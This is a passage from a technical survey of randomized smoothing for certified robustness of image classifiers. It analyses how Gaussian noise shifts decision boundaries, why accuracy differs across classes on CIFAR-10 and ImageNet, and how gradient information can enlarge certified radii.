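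Adversarial training, the main alternative to smoothing, is also linked to this flow. For two classes, it minimises the ordinary error plus the share of data that is correctly classified but lies within the attacker's reach ε of the boundary. That share is roughly ε times the size of the boundary, weighted by the density of the data, so reducing it favours shorter boundaries. In *A mean curvature flow arising in adversarial training*, Bungert, Laux and Stinson (2024) study a modified scheme that repeats this trade-off in rounds, each penalising the relabelling of a point in proportion to its distance from the previous boundary. They prove that, as ε goes to 0, the boundaries follow a mean curvature flow with an extra drift towards regions with less data.

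Their theorem assumes smooth, strictly positive data densities on a bounded convex domain and a smooth initial boundary inside it. It holds only until the flow first becomes singular, for example when a region pinches in two. It also depends on the added distance penalty, without which the repeated scheme would not move a smooth boundary at all once ε is small. Bungert and colleagues suggest that adversarial training may work because it shortens the decision boundary locally. A majority vote shortens the boundary too, but Gaussian noise does not depend on where the data lie, so it can push the boundary into a dense cluster of images as easily as into an empty region.

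### The average follows the mean and the vote follows the median

To compare the two rules directly, let m be a continuous margin, such as A's score minus B's, so that f returns A where m is positive. The score average returns A if the mean of m over the noisy copies is positive. The vote returns A if m is positive on more than half of them, which means that its median is positive. For a smooth m and little noise,

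mean of m(x + ε) ≈ m(x) + (σ²/2)Δm

median of m(x + ε) ≈ m(x) + (σ²/2)(Δm − nᵀHn).

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of m, n is the unit vector in the direction of its gradient, and nᵀHn is the second derivative in that direction. The median thus depends only on how m curves in directions tangent to the surfaces on which it is constant. Laux and Ullrich (2024), in *Median filter method for mean curvature flow using a random Jacobi algorithm*, call the bracket in the second formula the level set Laplacian and say that it corresponds to the median as the ordinary Laplacian does to the mean.

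Bending along the gradient doesn't affect the median, because the median depends on the order of the values and not on their spacing. If the margin m rises along a line through x, half of the noisy copies on that line lie ahead of x and have a higher margin, and the other half lie behind and have a lower one. Bending changes how much higher or lower these margins are, but as long as m keeps rising, half stay above the margin at x and half stay below. The mean does change, because it depends on the sizes of these differences.

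For example, the one-dimensional margin m(x) = eˣ − 1 has its boundary at 0 and rises more steeply above 0 than below it. At σ = 0.5, the margin over noisy copies of the input 0 has a mean of 0.13 and a median of 0. Averaging the margin moves the boundary to −σ²/2 = −0.125, which enlarges A's region, but a majority vote over the labels leaves the boundary at 0.

Rudd proves the rule for points spread evenly over a sphere around x instead of Gaussian noise. In two dimensions the sphere is a circle, and the curve on which m equals its median must split it into two equal arcs, so the curve crosses the circle at two opposite points. Because m has the same value at both points, the line between them must run almost at right angles to the gradient. The difference between the median and m(x) then comes from the second derivative along this line. In d dimensions, his formula for a sphere of radius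 σ√d differs from the Gaussian one by a factor of d/(d − 1), which is a difference of 0.03% for CIFAR-10.

The formula for the median agrees with the shift law. On the boundary, Δm − nᵀHn equals −K times the slope of m, so the median falls by (σ²/2)K times the slope. Dividing by the slope gives the distance by which the boundary moves, (σ²/2)K. Averaging the margin moves the boundary by the same amount plus a contribution from nᵀHn, the second derivative of m along its gradient, which can be positive or negative. The two rules therefore shift the boundary equally wherever this derivative is zero.

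Laux and Ullrich point out that a median filter commutes with relabelling, which means that applying any increasing function to the values before taking the median gives the same result as applying it afterwards. A vote therefore doesn't change if we replace m by m³ or 1,000m, or change the softmax temperature. Nonlinear rescaling can change the sign of a mean, however, so the choice of temperature matters when we average scores.

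The formula for the median also requires the noise level times the second derivatives to be small compared with the gradient. This fails at a peak of m, where the gradient is zero and there is no gradient direction to leave out. For example, m(x) = 1 − x² peaks at 0, where the median of the noisy values is 0.45σ² below the peak, although in one dimension the formula predicts no change. The proof by Laux and Ullrich treats such points separately.

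### From scores to labels

A score that climbs gradually from 0 to 1 lies between a smooth function and a label. Take f(x) = Φ(x/w), where w is the width of the climb. This function is itself the vote share that noise of level w would produce at a flat boundary. Further noise of level σ adds its variance, so

f_σ(x) = Φ(x/√(w² + σ²)).

The following values are for x = 1 and σ = 0.5. The last column applies the certified-radius formula to the exact average.

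| Width w | Base score | Smoothed score | Bias | σ² term | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.691 | 0.686 | −0.005 | −0.006 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.841 | 0.814 | −0.027 | −0.030 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.977 | 0.921 | −0.056 | −0.054 | 0.71 |
| 0.25 | 1.000 | 0.963 | −0.037 | −0.001 | 0.89 |
| 0 (label) | 1 | 0.977 | −0.023 | 0 | 1.00 |

The σ² term approximates the bias well when the climb is at least as wide as the noise. At w = 0.25 it misses almost all of the bias, because the base score is practically flat at x = 1 while many noisy copies land on the climb or beyond it. When each copy returns a label, the term predicts no change, but smoothing lowers the score from 1 to 0.977.

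In every row the boundary stays at 0, a distance of 1 from the input, but only the label certifies the full distance, because a sharp flat boundary is the theorem's worst case. A gradual climb lowers the average score without bringing the boundary any closer, so a gradual score certifies only the fraction σ/√(w² + σ²) of that distance. Labels have this advantage when the boundary is flat and the climb is symmetric, but the earlier softmax examples show that averaging scores can certify more in other cases.

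The boundary also moves gradually as the score's rise from 0 to 1 becomes wider. Suppose the score is Φ((eˣ − 1)/w), where eˣ − 1 is the margin from the earlier example and w sets the width of the rise. At σ = 0.5, the averaged score crosses one half at x = −0.005 for w = 0.1, at −0.063 for w = 0.5 and at −0.097 for w = 1. As w grows further, the crossing approaches −0.125, the boundary for averaging the margin itself. The shift is approximately −0.125 · w²/(w² + σ²), so it reaches about half its full size when w = σ.

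A network's softmax temperature acts like w. As the temperature rises, the average score goes from following the median of the margin, as a vote does, to following the mean. Liang treats labels and softmax scores as separate problems, the discrete and the continuous case, because they need different confidence bounds, but for the smoothing bias they are two ends of the same scale.

### When the two rules return different classes

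The vote and the score average can disagree, as they did in the earlier "cat" example, because the median of a class's score can differ from its mean. Suppose class A scores 0.9 on 40% of the noisy copies and 0.45 on the other 60%, with class B getting the rest of the score on each copy. A's mean score is 0.63, so the score average returns A. Its median is 0.45, so the vote returns B, which wins on 60% of the copies. At σ = 0.5, the score average certifies A to a radius of 0.17, and the vote certifies B to a radius of 0.13.

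A step in the score along one direction produces this distribution. Suppose A's score is 0.45 before the step and 0.9 after it. At σ = 0.5, an input 0.13 before the step has 40% of its copies land past the step. The vote's boundary stays at the step, but the score average returns A starting 0.61 before the step, where 11% of the copies cross. All of this shift comes from the score bending along its gradient, since the step's boundary is flat. The shift is far larger than those from gentle curvature because at a jump it grows in proportion to σ rather than σ².

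The better rule depends on how reliable the network's confidence scores are. Averaging the scores is useful if 0.9 indicates stronger evidence than 0.55, while voting prevents a few copies with overconfident scores from determining the result.

Attacks like that of Salman and colleagues test a vote by following the gradient of the score average. If the two rules have different boundaries, such an attack searches for the average's boundary instead of the vote's, so its failure is weaker evidence that the vote is robust. In the step example, the boundaries are 0.61 apart, as large as many certified radii.

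### How noise reaches distant boundaries

A noise vector has a length of about σ√d (28 for a CIFAR-10 image at σ = 0.5), but its component in any fixed direction is typically only about σ. Only the component perpendicular to a flat decision boundary can move a noisy copy across it, so a single flat boundary can change the labels of many copies only if it lies within a few σ of the input.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, prove the counterpart for single random directions. If the nearest flat boundary lies at distance D, a perturbation in a random direction typically needs a length of order √d·D to reach it, which is about 55D on CIFAR-10. They prove a similar result for a curved boundary only if its curvature κ is small enough that κD is at most 0.2/(Cd), where the constant C depends on the required confidence. Here κ is one over the radius of the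 largest ball that fits against the boundary from either side, at the point where this ball is smallest.

The shift law explains why the dimension appears in this condition. Noise in a random direction reaches the boundary when its level σ is about D. If all principal curvatures equal κ, the boundary moves by about dκD²/2, which is small compared with D only if dκD is small. A boundary with curvature κ departs from its tangent plane by κL²/2 at a distance L along it. In many dimensions, nearly every noisy copy travels about σ√d sideways, so it meets the boundary where the boundary has departed from the plane by about κσ²d/2. With κ = 0.001 and σ = 0.5, this distance is 0.38 for a CIFAR-10 image.

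Many flat boundaries can together have the same effect. Suppose A's region has 1,000 flat boundaries at right angles to one another, each 3σ from the input. Just 0.13% of the noisy copies cross any given boundary, but only 26% stay inside all of them, so A loses its majority. A spherical boundary can be much farther away and still make A lose. If f returned A everywhere within a distance of 25 of a CIFAR-10 image and nowhere else, A would lose practically every vote at σ = 0.5, even though the boundary is 50σ away.

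Fawzi and colleagues report that their estimates match state-of-the-art networks of the time very accurately, which suggests that the boundaries near ordinary images are fairly flat. Heavy noise can still change the majority vote. Direct sampling certified only 8.4% for Lin and colleagues' network trained without noise. A single flat boundary never changes the majority, so a result this low requires curvature, several boundaries, or regions of other classes farther out.

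The same long reach limits how precisely the shift law can predict a real network's behavior. The derivation approximates the boundary by a parabola, but in many dimensions the noisy copies meet the boundary at a distance of about σ√d from the input. So at σ = 0.5, a curvature measured within a distance of 1 of an image gives the right shift only if the boundary keeps the same shape out to a distance of about 28.

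## Which decision regions shrink, and which classes lose accuracy?

Smoothing moves a gently curved boundary by half the noise variance times its curvature. How much accuracy a class loses depends on how smoothing changes its whole region and on whether its images lie in the part the region loses. A ball is a useful first example because its vote share has an exact formula.

### A ball under a majority vote

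Suppose the base classifier f returns class A within a distance R of a point c, and class B everywhere else. A sphere of radius R in d dimensions has d − 1 principal curvatures, each equal to 1/R, so for small σ, smoothing moves the boundary inward by σ²(d − 1)/(2R).

For larger noise, it is easier to follow the squared distance from c. Take an input at distance s from c. The d − 1 sideways noise coordinates add about σ²(d − 1) to s², while noise along the line through c pushes inwards as often as outwards. The smoothed boundary therefore lies at a distance of about

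√(R² − σ²(d − 1)).

A ball-shaped decision region shrinks faster as σ² grows, because its boundary curves more sharply as the ball gets smaller. At σ = 0.5 in the space of CIFAR-10 images, a ball of radius 100 shrinks to radius 96, and one of radius 30 shrinks to radius 11.5.

A's share of the vote is highest at c itself, where it equals the probability that the noise vector is no longer than R. The squared length of the noise divided by σ² follows the chi-squared distribution χ²_d, the distribution of a sum of d squared standard normal variables. A therefore loses its majority everywhere once σ exceeds

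R/√(median of χ²_d).

A ball-shaped decision region of radius R disappears when σ reaches 0.85R for d = 2, 0.65R for d = 3, 0.14R for d = 50 and 0.018R for a CIFAR-10 image. Mohapatra and colleagues found the values for 3 and 50 dimensions numerically. At σ = 0.5, a ball in CIFAR-10 space keeps some of its region only if its radius is above 27.7.

In two dimensions the ball is a disc. With R = 1 and σ = 0.5, the boundary of the base classifier f is 1 from the centre, and that of the smoothed classifier g is 0.86 from it. Smoothing bias therefore shrinks the radius by 0.14. The vote share at the centre is 1 − e⁻² = 0.865, which gives a certified radius of 0.55. g keeps the same answer for another 0.31 beyond that radius, but the certificate can't show this because it uses only the vote share, which would be the same for a flat base boundary 0.55 away. Estimating the vote share from 100,000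 noisy copies typically lowers the certified radius to 0.54.

| σ | Smoothed boundary | Shift law | Share at centre | Certified radius at centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.9997 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.875 | 0.865 | 0.55 |
| 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.589 | 0.17 |
| 0.85 | none | 0.64 | 0.4995 | none |

With exact vote shares, the certified radius at the centre always falls as σ grows. But Mohapatra and colleagues plot a radius that first rises with σ and then falls. The rise must come from a cap on the vote share used in the formula, such as the cap that limits the radius to 3.81σ when 100,000 noisy copies are sampled. Heavier noise raises this limit but shrinks the ball. The largest radius achievable with any σ falls as the dimension grows, as their plots also show. For a ball of radius 1 with the 3.81σ limit, the certified radius at the centre is at most about 0.87 in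 two dimensions, 0.39 in 50 and 0.07 in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10.

### Which shapes can only lose

With two classes, smoothing never extends A's region beyond its convex hull, which is the smallest convex set that contains it. For any point x outside the hull, some flat boundary through x has the whole region on one side. Half of the noisy copies of x land on the other side, so A gets less than half of the votes and g returns B. A convex region is its own hull, so it can lose points to the surrounding class but can't gain any. Smoothing can fill in some of the dents or gaps in other regions, and it leaves a half-space unchanged.

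With more classes this argument fails, because A can win with less than half of the votes. Just outside a ball, A might get 45% while nine rivals share the rest equally, and the ball would then grow. Mohapatra and colleagues deal with this by using a condition that every winner must meet. Among c classes, the winner's share is at least 1/c. They enclose A's region in the smallest possible ball, of radius R, and prove two results about it:

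- The smoothed region fits in a smaller ball if σ is above R√c/√(2(d − 1)).
- The smoothed region vanishes if σ is above R√c/√d.

The second threshold on σ is sufficient but far from necessary. At σ = 0.5 with ten classes, it guarantees that a region in CIFAR-10 space vanishes if it fits in a ball of radius 8.8. However, the exact share of votes at the centre of a ball is below one tenth even when the radius is 27.3. In high dimensions nearly all noise vectors have almost the same length, so the critical radius is similar whether A needs a half or a tenth of the votes. The factor √c therefore makes the threshold about three times too high.

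Mohapatra and colleagues also study regions they call semi-bounded, which extend to infinity but fit inside a half-space. They model such a region as a cone and prove that smoothing moves the cone's tip inward by a distance proportional to σ. This follows because a cone looks the same at every magnification, so σ is the only length that can determine the distance. A smooth boundary moves inward by a distance proportional to σ², so sharp corners lose more when σ is small.

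The size of the retreat follows from the sideways noise, whose length is close to σ√(d − 1) in high dimensions. A point on the axis keeps its majority only if the cone is at least that wide there, so under a majority vote the tip retreats by about

σ√(d − 1)/tan θ.

The lower bound of Mohapatra and colleagues for two classes is 0.35 times this. A cone with θ = 83.2° is nearly a half-space, but with σ = 0.5 its tip still retreats by 3.3 in CIFAR-10 space, more than most certified radii. Their theorem guarantees shrinkage up to the same angle for ten classes on CIFAR-10, provided that σ is large enough. The limit is 76.7° for MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, and 75.2° for ImageNet.

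The certified radius is also smaller than the true distance to the surface when the decision region is a cone. Mohapatra and colleagues computed the ratio of the two for points on the cone's axis in 25 dimensions. The highest ratio over all noise levels was 0.84 for a half-angle of 80° and 0.49 for a half-angle of 10°.

A toy experiment by Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (*Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, 2022) is consistent with the growth with dimension. They placed one class in a narrow cone, with most of its points near the tip, and surrounded it with the other class. They trained networks without noise and then smoothed them. At σ = 1, accuracy fell from 86% in 18 dimensions to 83% in 60. At σ = 2, it fell from 71% in 180 dimensions to 62% in 400. The data also changed with the dimension, so the cone's geometry may not account for the whole decline.

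None of these theorems depends on where the images are. Mohapatra and colleagues use the volume a region loses as a proxy for lost accuracy. This proxy is poor in high dimensions, where almost all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface. When the ball of radius 100 shrinks to 96, it keeps only about 10⁻⁵³ of its volume, yet any image within 96 of the centre still gets the same label.

### Do real regions fit inside the cube of valid images?

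Mohapatra and colleagues apply their second theorem to images. Every value in a valid image is between 0 and 1, so valid images fill a cube whose corners lie √d/2 from its centre. Setting R = √d/2 and c = 2 gives a threshold of σ = 0.71 in any dimension. They therefore argue that if a class's region lies within the volume that the training images span, nothing in it can be certified at σ of 0.71 or more.

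The conclusion follows from the premise, but the true threshold for σ would be much lower. The exact formula gives a threshold of about 0.5 for the ball around the cube. For the cube itself, A does best at the centre, which is a uniform mid-grey image. A noisy copy of that image stays inside the cube only if all 3,072 values move by less than 0.5, and more than half of the copies stay inside only when σ is below 0.14. If the regions of CIFAR-10 classes ended at the faces of the cube, no class could win a majority anywhere at σ = 0.25, which researchers commonly use.

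Smoothed classifiers certify images at that level and far above it, so the premise is false. Mohapatra and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 classifiers had an average certified radius on correctly classified images of 1.07 at σ = 1 and 1.80 at σ = 3. A network assigns a class to any list of numbers, even one that is not a valid image. At σ = 0.5, about a third of the values in a noisy copy of the mid-grey image fall outside the range from 0 to 1, and the network still labels it. Training on noisy images therefore shapes the decision regions mostly outside the cube of valid images, where the votes come from.

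### Accuracy by class on real images

Mohapatra and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on images with Gaussian noise and smoothed the classifiers at the same noise level. The table gives the accuracy of the worst and best classes. It also gives the mean certified radius over all test images, with misclassified images counted as 0, and over correctly classified images only.

| σ | Worst class | Best class | Mean radius, all | Mean radius, correct |
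|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 68% | 93% | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| 0.25 | 55% | 89% | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| 0.50 | 42% | 82% | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| 1.00 | 21% | 73% | 0.50 | 1.07 |
| 1.50 | 10% | 61% | 0.44 | 1.25 |
| 2.00 | 5% | 53% | 0.38 | 1.40 |
| 3.00 | 1% | 41% | 0.32 | 1.80 |

(The 68% for ships at σ = 1.00, mentioned at the start, comes from the paper's text, whose tables give 73% for the best class.)

Class disparity doubles from 26 percentage points at σ = 0.12 to 52 at σ = 1.00. It then narrows to 40 points at σ = 3.00, but only because the worst class's accuracy is already close to zero and can't fall much further. The mean radius over all images peaks near σ = 0.5, although it is nearly the same at 1.00. Beyond the peak, the radius gained by images still classified correctly is smaller than the radius lost by images that drop to zero. Dividing the mean over all images by the mean for correct images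 gives the share of images that count as correct, which falls from about 82% at σ = 0.12 to 47% at 1.00 and 18% at 3.00.

To isolate the effect of smoothing at prediction time, Mohapatra and colleagues also smoothed networks trained without noise. The table gives the worst, median and best classes by accuracy.

| σ | CIFAR-10: worst, median, best | ImageNet: worst, median, best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78%, 91%, 96% | 14%, 78%, 100% |
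| 0.12 | 0%, 15%, 100% | 0%, 52%, 96% |
| 0.25 | 0%, 0%, 72% | 0%, 10%, 82% |
| 0.50 | 0%, 0%, 98% | 0%, 0%, 56% |

At σ = 0.5, more than three quarters of the classes in both datasets had an accuracy of 0%, while the best CIFAR-10 class had 98%. We would expect this if the network returned one class for almost every noisy image, regardless of its content. Curvature near the images can't fully explain this, because that class's region must cover most of the points where the noisy copies land, at a distance of about 28 from the originals. The network wasn't trained on such inputs, so it hadn't learned to classify them correctly. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) also attributes the poor performance of smoothed classifiers to base classifiers that aren't robust to Gaussian noise.

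### Noise in training pushes the other way

Training with noise enlarges the regions that smoothing would shrink. Mohapatra and colleagues explain that a compact class has more of its images near the boundary than a spread-out class of the same size. Noisy copies of these images can fall outside the boundary but keep the class's label, so training on them moves the boundary outwards. At σ = 0.12, this raises accuracy on the worst CIFAR-10 class from 0% to 68%. The enlargement doesn't exactly offset the shrinkage, and at high noise levels the compact class's region can end up too large.

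A small dataset on a line shows both failures. Class A has half of the data, all at 0. Class B has 40% of the data at −0.01 and 10% at 1. A classifier trained without noise can put its boundaries halfway between the clusters, so that A's region runs from −0.005 to 0.5. With σ = 0.5, A gets 35% of the votes at 0 and loses to B. The smoothed classifier g returns B at all three points, so its accuracy is 0% on A and 100% on B.

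Now train with noise of the same level. The best classifier for single noisy copies returns A wherever A's noisy data are denser than B's. The clusters at −0.01 and 0 overlap almost completely, so the heavier one wins, and A's region runs from −5.6 to 0.52. After smoothing, A wins at both 0 and −0.01. A's accuracy is now 100%, and B keeps only the far cluster, a fifth of its data. Training with noise has raised overall accuracy from 50% to 60% and reversed the class disparity. (Mohapatra and colleagues' theorem puts the gap in this example at 90 points, apparently because it counts the far cluster as a tenth of class B. The correct gap is 80 points.)

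A's region in such a mixture provably grows in proportion to the noise variance, provided that the small cluster is far enough away relative to its weight. The proof is for an idealised classifier based on the exact noisy distributions, so more training data would not remove the disparity.

Training also has a slightly different goal from prediction. It minimises the average loss over noisy copies, whereas the performance of g depends on the vote after averaging. Training usually uses one fresh noisy copy of each image per step. Mohapatra and colleagues tried more copies to approximate the average loss better. The table shows the resulting accuracy of the worst CIFAR-10 class, with its gap to the best class in brackets, in percentage points.

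| σ | 1 copy | 10 copies | 25 copies | 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67% (27) | 76% (20) | 78% (18) | 68% (29) |
| 0.25 | 55% (35) | 68% (24) | 65% (28) | 48% (36) |
| 0.50 | 46% (38) | 51% (33) | 52% (29) | 0% (87) |
| 1.00 | 22% (51) | 28% (46) | 27% (45) | 3% (61) |

Training with 10 or 25 noisy copies of each example raised accuracy on the worst class by 5 to 13 points and narrowed the gap between classes at every noise level. With 50 copies, the gap was wider than with one. Mohapatra and colleagues take this as a sign of a fundamental problem with noisy training data, but unstable training or unsuitable settings seem at least as likely. Adding copies only approximates the same average loss more closely, which shouldn't suddenly make accuracy on one class collapse, and they report no repeated runs for this comparison.

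### Abstentions and the choice of noise for each input

Some images count as lost without having crossed a decision boundary. Súkeník and colleagues divided the failures of Cohen and colleagues' classifiers, apparently those for CIFAR-10, into wrong answers and abstentions.

| σ | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 81.4% | 3.8% | 14.8% |
| 0.25 | 74.8% | 8.6% | 16.6% |
| 0.50 | 65.2% | 16.6% | 18.2% |
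| 1.00 | 47.2% | 29.0% | 23.8% |

Accuracy fell by 34 points between the lowest and highest noise levels, with 25 points due to abstentions and 9 to wrong answers. Súkeník and colleagues point out that many of the abstentions occur because CERTIFY requires the top class to get more than half of the votes, which would be unnecessary if the runner-up's share were estimated separately. If the accuracies by class in the earlier tables also count abstentions as errors, part of the class disparity has the same cause, since classes with close rivals would split their votes most often.

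Súkeník and colleagues also tested whether the disparity shrinks if the noise level varies with the input. Their rule uses less noise where training images are dense, because they expect decision boundaries to lie there. With constant noise, the standard deviation of accuracy across CIFAR-10 classes was 7.6 points at σ = 0.12, 9.7 at 0.25 and 12.2 at 0.5. With varying noise, it was practically the same at 7.6, 9.9 and 12.0, averaged over eight runs. On MNIST, it was below 1 point with either method. A certificate is valid only if the noise level changes very slowly between neighbouring images, so the rule could do little to reduce the disparity.

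### The worst class at a given radius

The accuracy gap between classes widens further when predictions must also stay the same within a given distance of the input. In *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, Jin, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured certified accuracy by class and tried to improve it. The table gives their results for Cohen and colleagues' 110-layer CIFAR-10 network at σ = 0.5, before and after ten more rounds of training with their method.

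| Radius | Overall, before | Worst class, before | Overall, after | Worst class, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 59.4% | 36% | 59.8% | 42% |
| 0.25 | 54.6% | 26% | 54.6% | 34% |
| 0.5 | 41.4% | 14% | 41.2% | 20% |
| 1.0 | 23.4% | 2% | 23.6% | 4% |

Salman and colleagues' adversarially trained network did better overall at radius 1.0, with 31.0%, but its worst class was also at 2%, so a higher average doesn't mean that every class improved.

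These figures come from 50 test images per class, so a single image changes a class's accuracy by 2 percentage points. Picking the lowest of ten noisy measurements also exaggerates the gap. If all ten classes had a true accuracy of 59.4%, the lowest measured accuracy would still average about 49%. The measured 36% is well below that, so the disparity is real, but gains of 6 or 8 points are only three or four images.

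Jin and colleagues' method starts from the confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier mistakes each class for each other class. Each column adds up to the error rate of one class. They bound the largest of these error rates by a constant times the matrix's largest singular value, a measure of its overall size, and then give extra weight in training to the mistakes that contribute most to this value. The constant is close to 1 in their simulations, but the simulated matrices are random, so their classes have similar error rates. If one class out of ten made all the errors and spread them evenly over the other nine, the constant would be 3. Because the bound is loosest when disparity is greatest, the method has to be justified by its measured results.

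They also tested a larger network on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The network was trained on 50 million images from a diffusion model (a generator that turns noise into pictures step by step). Accuracy at radius 0 was 64.8% overall and 26% for the class that the base model recognised worst. At radius 0.15, with the best of three noise levels, accuracy was 37.2% overall and 2% for that class. The bigger network and far larger training set therefore didn't remove the disparity.

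### Curvature or lost information?

Smoothing can lower accuracy for two different reasons. Noise can push enough samples across a curved decision boundary to change the vote. A different base classifier that assigns the same labels to clean images could avoid this loss. Noise can also hide the details that distinguish two classes, which limits the accuracy of every base classifier.

The second limit has a simple form. Take two images of different classes at a distance D. By the half-space argument behind the certificate, no base classifier can give them an average correct vote share above

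Φ(D/(2σ)).

For D = 1, this probability is 0.98 at σ = 0.25, 0.84 at σ = 0.5 and 0.69 at σ = 1. It never falls to one half, so noise alone narrows the majorities for the two images but doesn't force g to confuse them.

Even in the example on a line, some base classifier gets all three clusters right after smoothing with σ = 0.5. If A's region runs from −0.24 to 0.45, A wins at 0 with 50.03% of the votes and loses at the other two points. But the certified radius at 0 is then about 0.0004, and the standard procedure with 100,000 copies would almost always abstain. Training on noisy copies wouldn't produce this classifier, because it labels 54% of single copies correctly and the best classifier labels 57% correctly.

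On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, training with noise raised accuracy on the worst class from 0% to more than 40% on the same images with the same noise. Information lost to the noise therefore can't explain most of the collapse in ordinary networks, but the shape of their decision regions far from the clean images can. The cause is less clear for the noise-trained networks. Jin and colleagues improved accuracy on the worst class while keeping overall accuracy almost the same, which suggests that some of the remaining disparity depends on how training distributes errors between classes.

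Mohapatra and colleagues attribute the disparity to the geometry of the classes, and Súkeník and colleagues interpret this to mean that cats lie mostly in bounded, convex regions and ships in regions that expand. Neither group measured the curvature of the boundaries around cats or ships. Accuracy on cats may instead be low because cats differ from dogs mainly in fine detail, which noise hides first. A direct test would use a single noise-trained network and compare, for each class, f's label on the clean image with g's label. This would isolate smoothing bias, whereas comparing networks trained at different noise levels mixes it with the effects of the different training.

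Denoised classifiers, which pass each noisy copy through a denoiser before an ordinary network classifies it, would be a useful test case. According to *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), using diffusion models as the denoisers achieves state-of-the-art results. A search found no per-class accuracies for such models. A good denoiser should extend each class's region to where noisy copies of its images land, reducing the loss from geometry. But the limit of Φ(D/(2σ)) still applies, because the denoiser and network together form the base classifier.

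## Can extra information about the model enlarge the certified radius?

The standard radius allows for the worst case, in which the model's decision region is a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to the attacker's perturbation. Certifying a larger radius requires another fact about the model that rules this case out. The facts researchers have tried differ in how much they can enlarge the radius and in how many noisy copies of the input are needed to establish them.

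### The slope of the vote share

Near a flat boundary, class A's share of the vote changes quickly as the input moves, so a small slope is evidence that the base classifier is not a half-space. *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses this slope to compute a certificate.

Let G be the length of the gradient of A's vote share at x. For a given p_A, G can't exceed φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A))/σ, and only the half-space reaches this value. If G is smaller, we can ask again which base classifier f leaves A with the lowest share after a shift of length r, now with both p_A and G fixed. As before, only the position s along the shift matters. With two conditions to satisfy, the worst f returns A wherever

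exp((r·s − r²/2)/σ²) ≤ λ₁ + λ₂s,

where the constants λ₁ and λ₂ make p_A and G come out right. An exponential curve crosses a straight line at most twice, so A's region is a slab between two parallel flat boundaries. The boundary ahead of x takes votes from A as the input moves towards it. The one behind x lowers the slope at x.

If the boundaries lie at positions σw₁ and σw₂, they satisfy

Φ(w₁) − Φ(w₂) = p_A and φ(w₁) − φ(w₂) = σG,

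and the certified radius is the r at which Φ(w₁ − r/σ) − Φ(w₂ − r/σ) falls to one half. These equations give the following radii at σ = 0.5.

| p_A | Slope unknown | Half the largest slope | Slope of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| 0.99 | 1.16 | 1.21 | 1.29 |
| 0.999 | 1.55 | 1.59 | 1.65 |

When the slope is zero, the votes against A split evenly between the two sides of the slab, so only half of them lie beyond the boundary ahead of x. The radius for a 90% majority is therefore almost the same as the standard radius for 95%. Halving the opposing votes increases the radius only slightly when there are few of them.

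Levine and colleagues prove that their radius is tight, because some slab classifier attains it for every possible pair of p_A and G. No better proof can get a larger radius from the same two numbers, so the gains are small because the gradient adds little information, not because the proof is loose. Solving the equations for all values of p_A shows that the gradient adds at most about 0.46σ to the radius, and it adds that much only when p_A is near 70% and the gradient is exactly zero.

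The disc of radius 1 discussed earlier is a favourable case, because the vote share peaks at its centre, where the slope is therefore zero. At σ = 0.5, knowing this slope raises the certified radius from 0.55 to 0.74, while the true distance is 0.86. The certified radius remains below the true distance because the certificate also covers the case where all the opposing votes lie on two sides, whereas the disc's boundary surrounds the centre. On a two-dimensional spiral-shaped dataset, Levine and colleagues also found noticeable gains in the middle of a class that the other class surrounded on several sides. The gains were marginal overall, because the standard radii of the two classes already nearly touched in many places.

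Any gain is possible only because a smoothed vote share can't bend sharply. Its second derivative in a direction u of length 1 is

E[h(x + ε)((u·ε)² − σ²)]/σ⁴,

where h is 1 where f returns A and 0 elsewhere. This is lowest when h is 1 exactly where |u·ε| is below σ, which gives −2φ(1)/σ², or −0.48/σ². The highest possible value is 0.48/σ². These limits hold for every base classifier in any number of dimensions, so a share that is level at x can fall only gradually at first. Levine and colleagues point out that this restricts what smoothing can represent. Φ⁻¹ of the share has a slope of at most 1/σ, but some functions with that slope limit, such as one with a sharp ridge, can't come from Gaussian smoothing.

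### What the slope costs to measure

The certificate needs an upper bound on G, since a steeper slope means a smaller radius. (Levine and colleagues write "lower bound", apparently by mistake.) The gradient is the average of ε·h(x + ε)/σ², so the votes already contain the information needed to estimate its length, G. Levine and colleagues take the noisy copies in pairs, multiply the dot product of the two noise vectors by both votes, and average the results, which gives an unbiased estimate of σ⁴G². However, the dot product of two independent noise vectors has a typical size of σ²√d, which is much larger than σ⁴G² in high dimensions.

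With n pairs and failure probability η, their bound allows (σG)² to exceed its estimate by

4√(d·ln(1/η)/n).

For a CIFAR-10 image with 100,000 noisy copies and η = 0.0005, this allowance is 2.7. For a 90% majority, (σG)² can't exceed 0.03 anyway, so the measurement adds nothing. It can even reduce the certified radius, because the estimates of p_A and G must share the failure probability. Levine and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels, and even there significant gains required 10 million copies per image.

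Mohapatra and colleagues derived the same radius in their paper on higher-order certification. The number of copies their estimator needs grows with √d instead of d. They calculate that estimating every entry of the gradient would take 10 billion copies for a CIFAR-10 image and almost a trillion for an ImageNet image.

Levine and colleagues also propose a cheaper substitute, Gaussian dipole smoothing, which runs f on mirrored pairs x + ε and x − ε. If both copies in a pair get the wrong label, they lie in opposite directions, so a shift in one direction can't move the input towards both. Let S be the probability that both copies get label A, and N the probability that x + ε does but x − ε doesn't. At distance r, A's share is then at least

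Φ(Φ⁻¹(N) − r/σ) + Φ(Φ⁻¹((1 + S)/2) − r/σ) − Φ(Φ⁻¹((1 − S)/2) − r/σ).

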